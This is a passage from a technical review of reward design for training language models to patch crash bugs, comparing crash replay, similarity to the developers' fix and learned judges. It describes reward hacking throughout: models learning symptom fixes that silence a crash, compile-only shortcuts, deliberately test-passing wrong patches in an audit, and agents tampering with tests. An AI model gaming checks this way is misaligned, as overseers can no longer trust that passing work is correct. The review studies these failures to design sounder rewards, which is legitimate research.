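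Lbath and colleagues used GRPO to train a small set of added weights, keeping the original scaffold. They also tested a direct weight edit, in which an agent inspected the model and rewrote a few of its weights. In Gemma-4-31B, the edit changed 0.0002 percent of the weights and was meant to make the model start editing code when it was stuck reading. The table gives the share of bugs with an accepted patch on two benchmarks.

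| Method | Gemma-4-31B, SEC-bench | Gemma-4-31B, PatchBench | Gemma-4-E4B, SEC-bench | Gemma-4-E4B, PatchBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold | 45.5% | 5.3% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| Weight training | 57.5% | 17.0% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| Direct weight edit | 59.8% | 17.9% | 11.8% | 4.7% |
| ContraFix | 64.3% | 20.8% | 33.5% | 5.7% |
| Built scaffold | 77.7% | 18.5% | 40.8% | 10.4% |

For Gemma-4-31B, the built scaffold beat weight training by 20 percentage points on SEC-bench but by only 1.5 on PatchBench, a difference of less than one task out of 53. The lead on SEC-bench may be larger partly because the 40 bugs used to select scaffolds came from another part of that benchmark, and five of their seven projects also appear in the test set. The scaffold also led on a third benchmark, CyberGym-E2E, with 70.7 percent to weight training's 53.7 percent.

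The size of the lead also depends on when training stops. The 57.5 percent comes from a checkpoint after 384 training attempts. After 1,408, weight training also reached 77.7 percent on SEC-bench, which the built scaffold had reached after 190. Lbath and colleagues therefore say their method needs 7.4 times fewer attempts, but that count leaves out the runs used to choose between scaffolds. Testing three scaffolds on 40 bugs takes at least 120 runs in a normal round, more than the 48 training attempts.

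For the smaller Gemma-4-E4B, weight training produced no significant gain even after 3,584 attempts. The advantage formula helps explain why, because a group with no successes provides no training signal. If each attempt has a 4.8 percent chance of success, about two-thirds of groups of eight have none. Reinforcement Building can still use those attempts because the stronger agent reads what went wrong in them.

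### What the comparison leaves open

Lbath and colleagues trained the models' weights on "the binary execution reward of the benchmarks" rather than the stricter training oracle. That reward usually requires only that the program build and the reproducer stop crashing it. Because the two methods differed both in their reward and in whether they changed the scaffold or the weights, a gap between their results can't show whether a stricter reward produces better patches, or whether changing a scaffold works better than changing weights.

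Lbath and colleagues did not count symptom fixes in either group. Gemma-4-31B originally hit a limit before submitting a patch in 45 percent of its SEC-bench runs. Weight training lowered that share to 35 percent, and the built scaffold lowered it to 0.5 percent. Much of the improvement therefore came from submitting a patch at all, which is useful but does not show whether the patches themselves got better. Patch length does not indicate quality either, because the median stayed at four or five changed lines, and good and bad bounds checks are both about that size.

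In the built scaffolds, Gemma-4-31B's instructions tell it to find the invalid value and "do not just delete the crashing statement", while Gemma-4-E4B's forbid it to edit fuzz targets or remove functionality. But Gemma-4-E4B must also keep working until a tool called `fixcheck` prints "fixed locally", and `fixcheck` only rebuilds the program and replays the reproducer. The stricter oracle helped shape the scaffold, but the model still checks its patches against the basic one during a repair.

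GPT-OSS-120B's scaffold raised its success rate from 59.5 to 91.8 percent on SEC-bench, but only from 16.0 to 28.3 percent on PatchBench. PatchBench has both harder bugs and stricter checks, so the gap between the two does not measure how many patches fix only the symptom, though the SEC-bench score is clearly a poor guide to performance on harder bugs.

Reinforcement Building does not depend entirely on copying the developers' repairs. When Lbath and colleagues hid the fixes from the stronger agent, two shorter builds for Gemma-4-E4B still reached 20.2 percent on SEC-bench, compared with 4.0 percent for the original scaffold in the same runs. When Gemma-4-31B, a weaker model than that agent, rewrote its own scaffold, its success rate rose by only 6.5 percentage points.

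### Other models trained on sanitizer verdicts

Few published systems use crash replay to train the model that writes the patch. In *Teaching LLMs to Retrieve*, Team Atlanta used it to train a small model that reads a crash log and chooses which functions, structures and types to look up. A general-purpose model then writes the patch from the code the small model collected. The small model's reward depends on whether that patch compiles and fixes the vulnerability. According to Kim and colleagues, the small model makes several rounds of requests and earns a separate reward for putting them in a valid format.

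If the final test accepts symptom fixes, this training could teach the small model to retrieve just enough code for a guard at the crash site. Neither account compares the code the model retrieved for symptom fixes with the code it retrieved for correct repairs, so it is unknown whether this happened.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes large-scale training on sanitizer reports for the opposite task of writing an input that triggers a known bug. The model gets a reward only if the crash has the right error type and the right top function from the project's own code in the stack trace. Accepting any crash would be too lenient, because a large C or C++ project may have dozens of reachable crashes. Xiaomi also chose not to accept every input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the fixed one, because valid inputs would fail that test if the fix were incomplete, and unrelated changes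 between the versions could change the result.

Rewarding a model for writing inputs that crash a program is less prone to overfitting than using crash replay in repair, because one working input is enough to reproduce a bug. A model trained this way could also help a repair system by attacking its patches, as the second agent in P2Patch does.

### Similarity to the developers' fix

A reward can avoid running the program by comparing each patch with the developers' fix. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 50 papers and found that vulnerability repair usually relies on substitutes for execution, because the code in many vulnerability datasets cannot be built and run. Among the repair systems they discuss, PairCode and SecRepair reward textual similarity to the reference patch, while Vul-R2 uses a learned judge.

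The simplest similarity reward compares the text of two patches, which penalises a correct repair written another way. SeCuRepair tries to look past the wording. For a generated patch, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SeCuRepair*, define the reward as:

*R* = (*B* + *S* + *D* + *C*) ÷ 4

*B* is BLEU, the token overlap that DiffBLEU also uses. *S* is the share of the reference patch's syntax fragments that also appear in the generated patch, and *D* is the same share for data-flow paths between variables. *C* compares the shapes of the two control-flow graphs, which show the order in which statements can run. A patch that does not parse gets zero.

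Another weakness of the formula is that only *B* and *C* can penalise extra code, because *S* and *D* measure how much of the reference patch is present.

A similarity reward may also barely penalize small mistakes. In the FFmpeg bug described earlier, the correct check rejects an image if the remaining space is less than `width + 4`. A patch with `width + 5` rejects valid images, but it would score close to 1 because it has the same structure, data flow and control flow. In the image reader, allocating `n` bytes directly in `read_row` is correct, but it would score poorly if the developers had changed `new_row`. An advantage of a similarity reward is that it gives little credit for a guard at the crash site when the developers fixed another function.

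SeCuRepair starts with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. It first learns from explanations and patches written by GPT-5 mini, then trains with GRPO on groups of eight attempts. Training begins with fixes that change one or two regions of a function and adds more complicated ones later.

Yang and colleagues tested the model on vulnerabilities from projects that were not in its training set. They measured success with CodeBLEU, another similarity score:

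| Model | BigVul | PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.9% | 23.4% |
| SeCuRepair before reinforcement learning | 29.6% | 25.9% |
| SeCuRepair after reinforcement learning | 36.1% | 31.3% |

These gains are weak evidence of correctness, because CodeBLEU resembles the reward used to train the model. The four-part reward also improved CodeBLEU by about 8 percent, in relative terms, over a reward based on BLEU alone, but that result has the same limitation.

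A human review gives somewhat better evidence. Four experts rated how closely 309 of the patches matched the developers' fixes in meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. Fifty-eight percent of SeCuRepair's patches and 50 percent of GPT-4o's got at least a 3, which Yang and colleagues call a workable draft. But only 55 of SeCuRepair's patches got a 4 or 5, compared with 50 of GPT-4o's. Yang and colleagues did not build the patched programs or replay any exploits, so some of these drafts may leave the vulnerability open.

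They acknowledge that their reward is noisier than one based on running the program, and defend it as a way to use code that nobody can build. That defence is reasonable for old collections of isolated functions, but it applies less to OSS-Fuzz bugs, which come with reproducers. Xiaomi describes tens of thousands of confirmed OSS-Fuzz bugs as suitable for its training.

### Learned judges

The reward can also come from a model that judges whether a patch fixes the bug. According to *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (2025), Vul-R2 combines this judgment with similarity to the developers' fix and a check on the output format. A model judge can accept a correct repair that looks different from the developers' fix, and it doesn't require building the program.

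The objections to learned judges concern accuracy and consistency. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which leading models often failed to distinguish vulnerable functions from patched ones. Current models are much stronger, so that finding may no longer hold. Xiaomi objects to using a judge for its crashing inputs because the verdict on the same input changed from run to run. In GRPO, this noise could give two equally good attempts different advantages.

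Each kind of reward therefore fails in its own way:

| Reward | How a wrong patch can score well | How a correct patch can score badly |
|---|---|---|
| Crash replay | It stops the one crash that the oracle replays | The program runs further and reaches another bug |
| Similarity to the developers' fix | It looks like the fix but has a wrong detail | It repairs the bug in another place or another way |
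| Learned judge | It convinces the judge | The judge misunderstands it or changes its verdict |

Masud and colleagues recommend relying mainly on execution when a program can run, and warn against adding scores together so that similarity can make up for a failed test. They suggest requiring a patch to pass an execution check before any other score counts. For crash repair, this would stop a model from earning credit for a patch that resembles the fix but doesn't stop the crash. It would not by itself remove symptom fixes, because they do stop the crash and so pass the check.

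### An experiment with compile errors

The closest experiment to crash repair used programs that fail to compile. A patch can make such a program compile by deleting the faulty line or emptying a function, much as a patch can stop a crash without fixing the underlying bug. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-Coder-30B on 1,110 compilation failures from an internal build system, with eight attempts per failure, and tested it on 400 others.

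One reward checked only whether the program compiled. The share of attempts that compiled rose quickly and then fell back, while the share that were also correct stayed flat or fell slightly. The additional patches that compiled during the rise were therefore wrong. Li and colleagues interpret this as the model learning shortcuts, although they do not count the types of shortcut.

Another reward gave a patch 0.5 for compiling and another 0.5 if a judge, Kimi-K2.5, found it equivalent to the developers' repair. The 0.5 for compiling is meant to help early in training, when few attempts are fully correct. In the image-reader example, a similar scheme would give 1 to correct patches, 0.5 to symptom fixes and 0 to the rest. The advantages would be +1.44, +0.16 and −1.12, so training would still slightly encourage symptom fixes.

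Partial credit works worse on a bug that the model cannot repair. With five symptom fixes and three failures, each symptom fix would get an advantage of +0.77, the same as if it had earned full reward, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reduction.

To test whether partial credit helped, Li and colleagues continued training a partly trained model with either the layered reward or a strict one given only for correct repairs. The model solved 48.0 percent of the test tasks with the layered reward and 47.5 percent with the strict one, a difference of two tasks. With either reward, about 44 percent of the patches that compiled were wrong. In a third version, the judge also scored each step of an attempt, so that useful steps got more of the credit. This version solved 53.0 percent of the tasks, and 41 percent of its compiling patches were wrong.

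The judge that helped set the rewards also had access to the developers' repairs, so a team would need bugs that developers had already fixed to reproduce this method. Li and colleagues had no executable tests either, so "correct" here depends on a model's comparison of two patches.

### How often coding tasks reward wrong patches

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured the same weakness in ordinary coding tasks, but not in memory-safety bugs. In the first part of the audit, a model tried to write patches that would pass the tests for 49 Python tasks without solving the problem. Rajan then ran each passing patch beside the developers' fix and looked for inputs on which the two behaved differently.

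Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 22.4 percent of the tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8 percent. These rates overstate how many tasks accept a patch that fails outright, because some differences appeared only on inputs that the task description did not mention. The rates were 8.2 and 21.8 percent when counting only differences on inputs that the description mentioned.

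When Rajan removed the excerpt of the developers' fix from the attacker's prompt, about 31 percent of the passing "exploits" were still the developers' fix. If a bug is small and has good tests, fixing it can be the easiest way to pass. Crash replay offers less of this protection because a guard at the crash site is often easier to write than a repair.

The second part examined attempts that had already served as training data. Developers had fine-tuned an open coding agent on attempts that passed the tests. Rajan checked 873 of these whose patches differed from the reference fix. In 19.4 percent, the patch gave a different result on a case described in the task. A model reviewed those differences and judged 6.9 percent of the 873 to be wrong fixes. The figure for a second training set was 5.4 percent. A second model also reviewed the differences in the first set, and the share judged wrong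 by at least one of the two models was 10.5 percent. No human labelled the patches. One wrong fix skipped the exact path that the test checked.

Crash replay probably rewards wrong patches much more often than the tests used in ordinary coding tasks. In PVBench, 42 percent of accepted patches failed the developers' new tests. Ordinary coding tasks usually include such tests in the reward, but a crash reproducer is normally available before anyone has written them. PVBench's figure is only roughly comparable with Rajan's, because Rajan counted wrong fixes by a model's judgement and PVBench counted them by failed tests.

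### Does this training increase symptom fixes?

Nobody has shown that training a model on crash replay makes it write more symptom fixes. The formula predicts that such training will encourage symptom fixes, but not what the final mix of patches will be. Training may also teach a model to trace values and understand the code better, which would lead to more correct repairs.

The weight-trained Gemma-4-31B gives some support to this more hopeful possibility. Its success on PatchBench rose from 5.3 to 17.0 percent after training on the benchmarks' simple reward, so the training did more than teach it to silence one crash. But the model could also have produced more symptom fixes. To find out, Lbath and colleagues would have to report how many of its PatchBench patches, before and after training, stopped the original crash but failed the other checks.

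Evidence from other coding tasks is mixed. Li and colleagues' compile-only reward temporarily led to more incorrect patches. Rajan makes no claim about the effects of training, but cites a preregistered experiment on short Python problems in which leaky tests changed the held-out score by only 0.20 percentage points. Short problems may offer fewer shortcuts than a large C project, and the held-out score may not reflect a change in how the model exploits tests.

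Developers of large coding models already treat false rewards as a practical problem. *The Verification Horizon* reports that filtering out poor tasks and monitoring the agent's behaviour cut the share of tasks solved by cheating from 28.57 to 0.56 percent across three versions of a coding benchmark. The share solved without cheating rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent. Xiaomi sets the reward of a confirmed cheating attempt to zero before calculating the group's advantages. Both teams mainly describe agents that looked up solutions or tampered with tests. Such monitoring would find it harder to catch an agent that wrote an incomplete bounds check without trying to cheat, because the agent's behaviour may not look suspicious.

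A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model on the same bugs, one with the basic oracle and the other with a stricter oracle, then compare how many of each copy's crash-stopping patches fail PatchBench's full set of checks. Lbath and colleagues already have a stricter oracle, a suitable collection of bugs and a working setup for training model weights.
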